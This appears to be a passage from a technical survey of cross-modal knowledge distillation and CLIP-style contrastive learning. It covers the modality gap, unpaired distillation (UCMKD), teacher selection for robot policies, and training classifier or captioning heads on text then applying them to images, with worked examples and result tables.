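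Two other estimators gave values of 0.80 and 0.38 nats instead of 1.35. The disagreement doesn't change the result here, but it could in a close case, and the cancer data contain several. In three cancer cohorts, where the teachers received gene expression and the students received DNA copy numbers, the sign of the gap matched the sign of the change in the student's accuracy at all 15 combinations of cohort and noise level. For liver cancer, accuracy rose by 1.4 points when the gap was +0.004 and fell by 2.9 points when it was −0.005. Xie and colleagues held out a tenth of that cohort's 170 patients for testing, so one patient changes the accuracy of a single run by about six points.

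### A teacher that passes on irrelevant information

The MOSEI numbers suggest that information unrelated to the label could satisfy the criterion. The chain rule for mutual information confirms it:

I(H_T; H_S) − I(H_S; Y) = I(H_T; H_S | Y) − I(H_S; Y | H_T).

On the right, I(H_T; H_S | Y) is the information the two representations still share once the label is known, and I(H_S; Y | H_T) is the information about the label that the student's representation adds to the teacher's. The criterion therefore holds exactly when the first term is larger than the second. It does not require the teacher to have any information about the label.

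Suppose half of a set of video clips are positive and half negative, and half of each group are set indoors and half outdoors. The student's audio input contains the background (indoors or outdoors) and a tone of voice that matches the label 75% of the time. The teacher's representation contains only the background. The teacher's and student's representations then share 0.69 nats of information, while the student's has 0.13 nats about the label, so the criterion holds by a wide margin.

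Now suppose the teacher learned from footage in which outdoor clips were mostly positive. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 outdoors and 0.1 indoors. If P is the true probability of "positive" given what the student hears and q is the teacher's output, the distillation loss at τ = 1 is lowest when the student outputs

(P + λq) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a cheerful voice indoors gets (0.75 + 0.1)/2 = 0.425, which is negative, and a gloomy voice outdoors gets (0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575, which is positive. The student's answer now depends only on the background, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 50%.

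This is consistent with the Gaussian theorem, which requires a small λ and measures the information shared between outputs. Here the decisions flip only when λ is above 0.625. The student's best prediction depends only on the voice and the teacher's output depends only on the background, so the two share no information. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues measured whole representations instead, where the background contributes to the shared information.

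An accuracy check would rule out this teacher, but an accurate teacher can cause a related problem when the student has limited capacity. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher whose representation contains the label and an irrelevant coin flip. The label is 1 in 20% of cases, so it carries 0.72 bits of information, while the coin flip carries 1 bit. A student that can store only one binary value and maximises the information it shares with the teacher will therefore store the coin flip instead of the label.

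Dissanayake and colleagues propose to count only *redundant information*, meaning information about the label that is available from either representation. It equals I(Y; H_T) minus the smallest value that I(Y; H_T | H_S) takes over all joint distributions with the same label–teacher and label–student statistics. It is zero for the background teacher above. This measure is close to an information-theoretic version of Xue and colleagues' shared label-relevant features. Dissanayake and colleagues tested it only with teachers and students that both took images, so its usefulness across modalities is still an open question.

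### Matching features and labels without pairs

Inputs with similar embeddings can also have different labels in the two modalities. In *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the gap between modalities as a difference in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. They fine-tuned an image network on other data and tested how well it still separated photographs by class. Fine-tuning on spherically projected images improved the separation, while fine-tuning on muscle signals or sound recordings worsened it.

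Tran, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation without Paired Data*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, turn the same concern into a bound on the student's error:

err_S ≤ err_T + FA + LA.

Here err_S and err_T are the expected cross-entropy losses of student and teacher, whose encoders map into a common space. The *feature-alignment* term FA is τ·W. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the teacher's embeddings to turn their distribution into the student's. The constant τ (not a temperature here) limits how fast the teacher's loss changes with distance. The *label-alignment* term LA is the average, over the student's data, of

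−log p_S(y|z) + κ(y, z) · log p_T(y|z),

where p_S and p_T are the two heads' probabilities for label y at embedding z. The ratio κ compares how likely that label is at that embedding in the teacher's data and in the student's.

The proof defines M as the teacher's expected loss if its embeddings were distributed like the student's, and writes err_S − err_T as (M − err_T) + (err_S − M). The first term is at most FA, because moving an embedding by a distance d changes the teacher's loss by at most τ·d. The second term equals LA.

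So LA already contains the student's error. Subtracting err_S from both sides leaves M ≤ err_T + FA, which no longer includes the student's head. The bound is correct, but it can't be used to predict whether a student will do well, because computing LA requires already knowing the student's error.

It does show why matching features alone can hurt. W compares two sets of embeddings without using their labels, so FA is zero even for the half-turn that swapped dogs and cats in the earlier example. A student with its own head can relearn which class is which, but in less symmetrical cases the matching may push together classes that were separate in the student's own data.

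The algorithm, UCMKD, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current student.
2. Adjust the copy's encoder so that its embeddings move closer to the teacher's embeddings of unrelated examples. An approximate version of W measures the distance.
3. Adjust the copy's encoder and head to lower LA, using the teacher head's probability for the correct label as an estimate of κ.
4. Compute the copy's loss on the true labels and use that gradient to update the original student.

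The estimate of κ is meant to switch the teacher off where it contradicts the label, since LA becomes the ordinary label loss as κ goes to zero. With this estimate, the loss for one example is −log p_S + p_T·log p_T. The term p_T·log p_T is lowest when p_T is about 0.37, so it does not reward embeddings that the teacher's head classifies correctly with confidence. It also doesn't involve the student's head, which learns only from labels. So the teacher probably helps through the embeddings, unless the gain comes from the copy-and-update loop itself. Removing the teacher but keeping the loop would show which explanation is right, but none of the ablations does this.

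Tran and colleagues created unpaired data by shuffling one half of four audio-visual datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows ordinary distillation with the original pairs.

| Student | Labels only | Feature matching | UCMKD | Paired distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE, vision | 27.7 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 29.9 |
| AVE, audio | 50.1 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 49.0 |
| RAVDESS, vision | 65.5 | 65.4 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
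| RAVDESS, audio | 70.7 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| CREMA-D, vision | 71.5 | 69.2 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| CREMA-D, audio | 62.0 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| VGGSound, vision | 41.7 | 41.1 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| VGGSound, audio | 54.4 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 51.7 |

Feature matching did worse than labels alone on seven of the eight tasks, though often by less than the variation between runs. UCMKD beat labels alone on all eight, by 3.7 points on average, and beat paired distillation on six. The paper's text gives the average gain over labels alone as 14.3%, which does not match its results.

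The unpaired halves here still have labels and cover the same classes, which makes the problem easier than translating between embedding spaces with neither pairs nor labels. Both halves also describe the same set of events, since shuffling only removes the pairing. A tougher test on RAVDESS used different clips for each modality, with added noise and unequal class frequencies. The vision student still scored 64.2%, compared with 51.5% from labels alone, and the audio student scored 51.6%, compared with 45.0%.

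When pairs were available, UCMKD had the highest accuracy on five of the eight tasks, but C2KD did much better on RAVDESS audio (82.8% against 75.1%) and VGGSound audio (61.9% against 56.0%).

### Robot policies and what happens next

A robot policy has no class labels, so "relevant to the task" has to mean relevant to the next movement. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. During fine-tuning, an extra loss pulls the model's internal image features towards those of a frozen teacher. Teacher and student see the same camera images, but most of the teachers receive no instruction and have never learned to act.

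The main student was π0.5, a large pretrained policy. It learned 16 simulated two-armed tasks from 50 demonstrations each. Without a teacher, it succeeded in 84.0% of trials in the training environment and in 58.1% when the simulator added distracting objects and changed textures and lighting. Eleven of the 14 teachers were off-the-shelf vision encoders. None of these improved success in the training environment by more than a point, and all of them lowered it by 10 to 39 points under the changed conditions. VGGT, an encoder trained on 3D geometry, gave a 5-point lead in the training environment after 5,000 training steps, but the lead was gone by 25,000.

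Zhang and colleagues score a teacher by whether situations with similar features call for similar actions. For each situation in the demonstrations, they find the ten nearest in the teacher's feature space within the same task and compare the expert's next 50 steps. The *behavioral structure metric* is

1 − (average action difference to those ten) / (average action difference to random situations),

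averaged over situations and tasks. It is 1 if the neighbours' actions are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than chance. Background information that both models represent earns a teacher nothing here unless it predicts movement, so the metric avoids the flaw in the mutual-information criterion.

Across the 14 teachers, the metric had a correlation of 0.87 with the student's success under changed conditions, compared with 0.17 for accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test. But the 0.87 depends heavily on the extremes, which include a randomly initialised network and a policy trained on the changed conditions. Among the 11 ordinary encoders, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.74. It falls to almost exactly zero without the two lowest-scoring encoders, so the metric can identify very bad teachers but does not rank the reasonable ones.

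It seems to matter more whether the teacher scores higher than the student does before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues aligned four students to DINOv2, an encoder that was trained on images without captions and scores 0.509.

| Student | Student's own score | Change in success, points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.314 | +8.3 |
| SmolVLA | 0.459 | +4.3 |
| π0 | 0.522 | −4.7 |
| π0.5 | 0.544 | −11.9 |

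The same encoder thus helped the two students that organised situations less well by action and harmed the two that organised them better. Some teachers didn't fit this pattern. A fine-tuned π0 policy scored well above π0.5, yet teaching with it lowered π0.5's success under changed conditions by 9 points. VGGT scored below SmolVLA but raised SmolVLA's success by 1.4 points, which could be noise. Only the policy trained on the changed conditions clearly helped π0.5, and that training gave it an advantage no vision encoder could have. A sizeable gain seems almost always to require a teacher that scores higher than the student, but a higher score doesn't guarantee one.

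Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher that scores higher than the student and turning alignment off once the student outscores it. With DINOv2 as the teacher, this raised SmolVLA's average success from 31.6% to 36.2%, about the same as aligning throughout training (35.9%). On a real two-armed robot, the aligned policy succeeded in 22 of 60 trials and the unaligned one in 18 of 60, but there were too few trials to tell the two policies apart.

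## How CLIP makes image and text encoders interchangeable

Unlike distillation, which copies an existing model, CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together until a vector from one can replace a vector from the other. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, which was trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web.

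### The contrastive loss

Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs, with N = 32,768 in the original CLIP. The image encoder turns image i into a vector, and the text encoder turns caption j into a vector with the same number of entries. Dividing each vector by its norm gives unit vectors u_i and v_j, whose dot product s_ij = u_i · v_j is their cosine similarity. The similarities for the whole batch form an N-by-N matrix with the matching pairs on the diagonal.

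The loss is the average of two cross-entropies, one along the rows and one down the columns:

L_image = −(1/N) Σ_i log[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

L_text = −(1/N) Σ_j log[exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ_i exp(s_ij/τ)]

L = (L_image + L_text) / 2.

L_image is low when each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and L_text is low when each caption matches its own image better than the other images. The temperature τ is learned, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues stop it from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable.

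Suppose a batch has three pairs with these similarities.

| | Dog caption | Cat caption | Car caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Cat photo | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Car photo | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At τ = 0.1, the softmax along the rows gives the correct captions probabilities of 0.71, 0.24 and 0.94, so L_image is (0.35 + 1.41 + 0.07)/3 = 0.61. The softmax down the columns gives the correct photos probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.94, so L_text is 0.55. The overall loss is the average of the two, 0.58. Most of L_image comes from the cat photo, which is closer to the dog caption than to its own. A gradient descent step on L_image raises this photo's similarity to the cat caption and lowers its similarity to the other two, about seven times as strongly for the dog caption as for the car caption. At τ = 0.01, the same matrix gives a loss of 1.90, because the lower temperature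 penalises the cat photo's mismatch much more heavily.

Adding the same constant to all nine similarities would leave the loss unchanged. Matching pairs therefore only have to be closer together than mismatched ones, so an image and its caption can stay quite far apart. The average distance of 1.18 between a COCO photograph and its caption corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.30. Much of that distance is the *modality gap*, a separation between image embeddings and text embeddings that remains after training.

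Radford and colleagues first tried to train the image encoder by predicting captions word by word. The model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast when it instead predicted which words occur, regardless of order, and switching to the contrastive loss made learning another four times as fast.

### A sentence as a classifier

To sort photographs into K classes, the text encoder embeds one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog." This gives K unit vectors t_1, …, t_K. The probability of class k for an image with embedding u is

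exp(t_k · u/τ) / Σ_j exp(t_j · u/τ).

This is a linear classifier with t_k as the weight vector for class k and no bias term. The text encoder computes these weights from words, whereas a classifier usually learns them from labelled photographs. The choice between "dog" and "cat" depends only on (t_dog − t_cat) · u, so any offset shared by all text embeddings cancels out.

The classifier works because CLIP's training task is also a form of classification. Each row of the similarity matrix is a classification problem with 32,768 classes, and each class has one caption and one photograph. Switching to a new set of classes only requires new captions. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the text embeddings in CLIP classification as fixed classification weights.

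In 2021, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without training on ImageNet's labelled images. A 2017 attempt to do the same had reached 11.5%. CLIP's accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

The wording of the sentence matters because it determines the weights. A class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called "crane" and another for the machine. Using "A photo of a …" instead of the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings raised it by another 3.5.

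Radford and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, which allows a comparison between text-derived and trained weights on the same image encoder. On average over 20 datasets, the text-derived weights did about as well as weights trained on four labelled images per class. They matched weights trained on 16 images per class on ImageNet, but did worse than weights trained on one image per class on flower species and satellite images. Weights trained on all the labels beat the text-derived ones by 10 to 25 points on most datasets, so the image embeddings contained information that the weights derived from class sentences did not use. CLIP was also weak at counting objects, detecting tumours in lymph-node images and judging the distance to the nearest car.

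### When a larger text encoder hurts

The text encoder produces the classifier's weights, but making it larger can reduce CLIP's performance without task-specific training ("zero-shot"). In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) paired each of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with each of six text encoders (3 to 145 million). They trained all 30 combinations from scratch on each of two public datasets, CC3M (roughly 3 million pairs) and CC12M (roughly 12 million). For most image encoders, zero-shot performance peaked at a moderate text encoder size and then fell.

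The table gives the average score over 30 zero-shot tasks for an image encoder of 86 million parameters trained on CC12M.

| Text encoder | Average score |
|---|---|
| 18 million parameters | 38.1 |
| 37 million | 38.2 |
| 63 million (the usual size) | 37.7 |
| 145 million | 37.0 |
| 145 million, with doubled weight decay | 39.3 |

The drop from 38.2 to 37.0 is small, but it held up over three random seeds (p = 0.04), and smaller image encoders showed larger drops.

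Char and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Larger text encoders lowered the contrastive loss on the training pairs but raised it on COCO and Flickr photographs. Doubling only the text encoder's *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, more than reversed the drop. Raising only the image encoder's weight decay made the drop worse.

Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings did not get worse as the text encoder grew. The image encoder was therefore still learning useful features, but those features matched the text embeddings less well.

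This does not show that widely used CLIP models have oversized text encoders. CC12M is about 3% of the size of the original CLIP dataset, and Char and colleagues say that the effect might shrink or disappear with more data. Even on CC12M, the effect was absent with the largest image encoder. Radford and colleagues had found only that CLIP's performance depended less on the text encoder's size, so they scaled it less.

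### What the two encoders share

CLIP's image and text encoders share only an output space. They take different inputs, have separate weights, and don't share information that only one modality contains. The loss trains the image encoder to represent whatever helps distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch. If captions rarely mention the number of objects or their positions, the encoder gets little training to represent them.

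Word order is a well-known example. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) cites a 2023 benchmark on which leading vision-language models treated captions almost as unordered bags of words. The benchmark's creators suggest that models can usually find the right caption without knowing which object is doing what to which.

Yamamoto and colleagues then tested whether contrastive training can teach spatial relations at all. Each image was a row of ten pixels, with each object occupying one pixel, and each caption had the form "X is on the left of Y". When the training data included enough kinds of object, the encoders also correctly matched images and captions for pairs of objects they had never seen together. The training data contained both orders of each pair, so a model that ignored order could not do well. Web captions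 rarely come in such pairs, so the weakness seems to lie more in the data than in the loss. Real photographs are far more complicated, though, and the same training might not be enough for them.

The shared space is also specific to one pair of encoders. In *CLIP-RD*, Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating all image and text embeddings together changes none of their similarities. Two CLIP models could therefore produce identical similarity matrices and still be as incompatible as the two sets of dogs and cats in the earlier example. A text embedding from one would be useless as a classifier for the other's images.

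### Attaching a separately trained image encoder

An image encoder trained without text can still use CLIP's text-derived classifiers if its embeddings can be converted into CLIP's. In *Zoom-shot*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024) do this with a linear map. They pass unlabelled photographs through both the new encoder and CLIP's image encoder, then train the map to turn the new encoder's embedding of each photograph into CLIP's. This requires no captions because CLIP has already connected images to text, but both encoders must process the same photographs.

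The loss has three parts:

- the squared difference between the mapped embedding and CLIP's,
- a cycle loss, which requires image and text embeddings to survive conversion into the other space and back, and
- a distillation loss, which matches CLIP's similarities to 50 general sentences such as "a photo of a building".

Shipard and colleagues trained the map for one pass over a fifth of ImageNet's images. The table shows accuracy in per cent with DINOv2 as the new encoder. For the last column, they fitted the map on unlabelled training images from the dataset being tested.

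| Test dataset | CLIP | DINOv2, map from ImageNet | DINOv2, map from same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 90.6 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.7 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 54.3 | 29.3 | 58.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 71.2 | 25.3 | 74.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 63.5 | 5.3 | 58.5 |

DINOv2 could barely distinguish car models with the map fitted on ImageNet, but it came within five points of CLIP with a map fitted on unlabelled pictures of cars. DINOv2's embeddings therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the ImageNet map failed because it was fitted on the wrong kind of image.

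Shipard and colleagues attribute their improvement over an earlier linear method to the added information from text. Their ablation, which used a small MobileNet encoder, only partly supports this. The squared difference alone gave an average accuracy of 23.9%. Adding the cycle loss raised it to 28.4%, and adding the comparison with sentences raised it to just 29.1%. The cycle loss does include text embeddings, but they did not test the embeddings' contribution separately.

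### Binding sound, depth and motion through images

Other modalities can join the space in the same way if their data comes paired with images. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) froze the image and text encoders of an open version of CLIP, then trained new encoders for sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings, using the contrastive loss between each of these and the corresponding image or video. The sound encoder, for instance, learned from videos and their soundtracks, without any text.

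Text embeddings worked as classifiers for sound in ImageBind. On ESC, a set of 50 kinds of environmental sound, ImageBind reached 66.9%, compared with 68.6% for AudioCLIP, which was trained on sounds paired with class names. On the larger AudioSet, ImageBind had a mean average precision of 17.6, compared with 28.4 for AudioCLIP. ImageBind also classified 54.0% of depth maps of indoor scenes from the NYU dataset correctly, compared with 41.9% for CLIP when it was given the depth maps as greyscale images.

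Nothing guarantees this indirect alignment. By the triangle inequality, the distance between a sound and a text is at most the sound's distance to an image plus the image's distance to the text. If both distances were 1.18, as between CLIP's photographs and captions, the limit would be 2.36, which is more than the largest possible distance. The sound encoder also has little in the image to match when a sound's source isn't visible, like the violin played out of frame in the earlier example.

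Some successors align other modalities with text instead of images. *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes LanguageBind, which aligns video, infrared, depth and sound with text, and UniBind, which aligns every modality with centres computed from text that a language model has expanded. Pairing with text makes details that captions leave out harder to learn, but a sound's source no longer has to be visible.

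### Distilling CLIP into smaller encoders

A smaller CLIP can learn from a larger one by distilling the image and text encoders together. Each student encoder takes the same kind of input as its teacher, which avoids the mismatch that made it difficult to match features between faces and voices. *CLIP-KD* (2023) reports that simply minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's embeddings was the best single method, adding 3.6 points on ImageNet.

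Another option is to train the student to match its teachers' similarity matrices. The ordinary contrastive loss treats every caption except the correct one as equally wrong. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) instead use the probabilities from the teachers' similarity matrices as targets, so a dog caption can count as less wrong for a cat photo than a car caption does. They compute the teachers' embeddings in advance, from the same random crops that the student later receives.

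They tested a small model on 12.8 million images and dropped the ordinary contrastive loss entirely when distilling.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Web captions | 49.9 |
| Web and machine-written captions | 54.9 |
| Web captions, distillation | 59.5 |
| Both captions, distillation | 63.0 |

Distillation helped more than better captions did, and most of its benefit remained when the captions improved. The largest teachers did not produce the best students. When trained on machine-written captions, one student reached 65.5% with a ViT-L teacher but only 64.0% with the larger ViT-H. In the full-scale runs, MobileCLIP2-S4 matched SigLIP-SO400M, a strong contrastive model from Google, on ImageNet with half as many parameters.

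A student trained only to match its teacher's similarities can end up with embeddings that are rotated relative to the teacher's, so its image encoder won't work with the teacher's text embeddings. Chung and colleagues add losses that compare the student's embeddings directly with the teacher's, within and across modalities. Their student reached 57.2% on ImageNet, 1.8 points more than with CLIP-KD. Preventing rotation doesn't fully explain this gain, because CLIP-KD also minimises the distance between student and teacher embeddings, which already rules out an arbitrary rotation.

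### Learning a visual concept from a description

Naming a class is no use if the image encoder doesn't connect the name with the right visual features. One of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32, recognised none of the test photographs of a moongate, a circular opening in a garden wall. Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, taught it the concept using only text:

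1. A language model describes the object without naming it, for example as "a perfectly circular archway" of cut stone.
2. Starting from random noise, an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image for 5,000 steps until its embedding is close to that of the description. They generate ten such images.
3. The image encoder trains briefly on these images, now with the object's name added to the description. The text encoder stays frozen.

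The result depends on the learning rate in the third step. At 2×10⁻⁵, accuracy on real moongates rose from 0 to 60%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. At 4×10⁻⁵, accuracy on moongates reached 100%, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 50.4%. The larger ViT-L/14 lost only 0.7 points on ImageNet while its accuracy on tonometers, which measure eye pressure, rose from 32% to 100%. These tests used only 10 to 20 photographs per concept. The best learning rate also varied between concepts, so it would be hard to choose without real photographs.

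It is also unclear how much of the improvement requires training, because the main results don't include a baseline in which the unmodified model uses the description as the class sentence.

The method can only recombine features the encoder already has. MedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on chest X-rays, improved from 83.9% to 92.9% at recognising malignant lung nodules but did not improve on benign ones, which are harder to distinguish by eye. When Barbano and colleagues taught the ordinary ViT-L/14 five chest conditions, its accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 25.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed at zero on the two conditions it had never recognised. It rose from 36% to 93% on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) but fell from 60% to 4% on atelectasis (a collapsed lung). Much of the change may therefore be a shift from one answer to another.

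## Training on text and running on images

CLIP's class sentences can serve as a head without any training. In the COCO experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a head on caption embeddings and ran it on photographs, so only the captions needed labels. The head can be a classifier, a captioning network or a robot's policy, and it can also be trained on images and run on text.

The obvious obstacle is the modality gap, because the head receives vectors from a region where it had no training data.

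### Where the gap comes from

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions with CLIP. The image and caption embeddings occupied completely separate regions, and their means were 0.82 apart. Models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences had similar gaps.

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, describe the difference between the two embeddings of a pair as

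e_image − e_text = c + ε,

where c is the same for all pairs and ε varies from pair to pair. The average COCO distance of 1.18 corresponds to a squared distance of about 1.39. The constant part contributes 0.82² = 0.67, or roughly half. Subtracting it would still leave a typical pair about 0.85 apart.

Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Each random initialisation gave a different cone, even for the same inputs, so two encoders start with their embeddings in different regions.

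Training can also open a gap. Liang and colleagues trained one CLIP model from an ordinary start, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. Before training another, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, moving the text and image clusters together increased the contrastive loss, while fine-tuning at 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

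Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why training may leave an existing gap open. If all images have the same coordinate a along some direction and all captions have the same coordinate b, that direction adds a·b to every similarity, which does not affect the loss. They prove that when the modalities start as two tight, distant clusters, gradient descent first shrinks each cluster along the line between them. Once no variation is left along that line, gradient descent does not move the clusters together. This last step assumes that each image and each caption receives a total softmax weight of one, which was approximately true late in their simulations.

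Others attribute the gap to *dimension collapse*, where embeddings vary in only some of the available dimensions. In an untrained CLIP with 512 dimensions, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy found that 25 dimensions held 99% of the variance in image embeddings, while caption embeddings needed 230. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that no gap remains at the lowest possible contrastive loss unless the modalities are confined to different subspaces. But Chowers and colleagues found a gap even with simulated points that initially varied equally in every direction. The two results are compatible because gradient descent can stop far from the best solution when the loss is already close to zero.

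*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes the gap to captions containing less information than images. A caption like "a dog on grass" fits many photographs, and its embedding cannot match all of theirs. The paper attributes contrastive models' bias towards objects to the same imbalance. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, with six image-text pairs, the loss pushed the modalities apart only if two of the pairs were mismatched. A vague caption could act much like a mismatched one, so the two explanations may be connected. This effect might be why the gap reopened in the model that started almost without one.

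### When a constant offset changes the decision

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, one for meaning and one for the gap. The texts are at (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the matching images are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A head trained on the texts has weights (1, 0.8) and bias 0.8, and a positive score means "dog".

| Item | Embedding | Score | Score after shifting the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog text | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
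| Cat text | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Dog image | (1, 1) | 2.6 | 1 |
| Cat image | (−1, 1) | 0.6, wrong | −1 |

The weight of 0.8 on the gap coordinate caused no errors during training. Every text has a value of −1 on that coordinate, so the weight contributes −0.8, and the bias cancels this by adding 0.8. For images, the weight contributes +0.8 and the bias still adds 0.8. The total error is 1.6, enough for the model to classify the cat as a dog.

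The fix is to subtract the difference between the means, (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2), from every image vector. This doesn't require paired images and text, but the two samples should cover similar content. If the text sample is mostly about dogs and the image sample mostly shows cats, the difference between the means includes some of the difference between dogs and cats.

When a classifier picks the highest-scoring of several classes, an offset g changes the score of class k by w_k·g, where w_k is that class's weight vector. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same for every input only if w_k·g is equal for all classes. If the changes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the third class wins wherever it previously trailed the leading class by less than 0.4. If the classifier instead makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each object, as in the COCO experiment, even an equal change can push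 scores across their thresholds, so each w_k·g has to be zero, or at least small compared with the margin.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran that experiment, prove that a head meets the stricter condition automatically if it is linear and trained with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights. The proof also requires the gap to be exactly constant and orthogonal to the directions in which the embeddings vary, and the embeddings to have mean zero in every direction other than the gap. A weight along the gap then brings no benefit, so training sets it to zero. Real pairs also differ by ε, which the proof does not cover.

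### Swapping classifiers between modalities

Zhang and colleagues tested linear heads in both directions. They used captions written by people for COCO, and for ImageNet they inserted 1,000 class names into 80 templates such as "a photo of a …", which gave 80,000 sentences. The table gives micro-F1 for COCO and accuracy for ImageNet, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they subtracted each modality's own mean before training and testing.

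| Training and test data | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, images to captions | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.655 |
| COCO, captions to images | 0.698 | 0.532 | 0.578 |
| ImageNet, images to sentences | 0.709 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet, sentences to images | 0.997 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

An ImageNet head trained on images was more accurate on sentences than on photographs, presumably because each sentence names the class. When a head was trained on sentences, its accuracy fell from almost perfect on sentences to about half on photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to training sentences that were too uniform to teach a good decision boundary. The offset between image and text embeddings seems to be a minor problem here, since subtracting the means raised accuracy by only one point, and lowered it by one point for a small nonlinear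 head.

Training on such sentences may be worse than not training at all. The moongate experiments used class sentences directly as weights, and a CLIP model of the same size reached 58% on ImageNet.

Text can also correct a classifier that was trained on images. Zhang and colleagues trained a head to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of each group appeared against its usual background. It correctly classified only 32% of waterbirds photographed on land. Zhang and colleagues then trained it further on sentences describing birds outside their usual settings. Accuracy rose to 56% for waterbirds on land and from 65% to 83% for landbirds on water, but fell by one percentage point for landbirds on land.

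Tests on sentences had also predicted the original failure, with an estimated accuracy of 33% for waterbirds on land. Such tests are not always reliable, though. For a classifier of coloured shapes, the estimate from sentences was 50% for pink triangles, but the accuracy on images was 99%.

Kim, Bae and Kim (2025), in *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*, used text to improve heads that already worked well. They trained linear heads on CLIP's image embeddings and then on ten descriptions per class, written by GPT-3.5 and selected using an automatic score. Accuracy rose on all nine datasets, with gains ranging from 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet to 3.8 points on bird species (from 71.3% to 75.1%). The choice of text mattered, since descriptions from four earlier methods all lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 or 0.9 points.

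### Captioning from text alone

A caption generator has to produce a whole sentence from an embedding, so it is a harder test than a classifier. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy trained one without any images. CLIP's text encoder turned a COCO caption into an embedding, a small network converted the embedding into a prefix for the language model GPT-2, and GPT-2 learned to reproduce the caption. At test time, they replaced the caption's embedding with a photograph's.

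They tried two corrections. One subtracts each modality's mean from its embeddings. The other adds random Gaussian noise to the text embeddings during training, so that GPT-2 learns to produce the same caption for nearby vectors. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the output matches human-written captions, with extra weight on informative words.

| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
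| No correction | 13.0 |
| Means subtracted | 25.2 |
| Noise added | 87.6 |
| Both | 93.3 |

Removing the constant offset helps far less than adding noise. This is consistent with the COCO distances, where about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption remains after the means are subtracted. Noise also makes the generator less sensitive to the offset, which may be why it works so well alone. CapDec, an earlier method that uses only noise, reached 91.8, so the full procedure improved on the previous best by 1.5 points.

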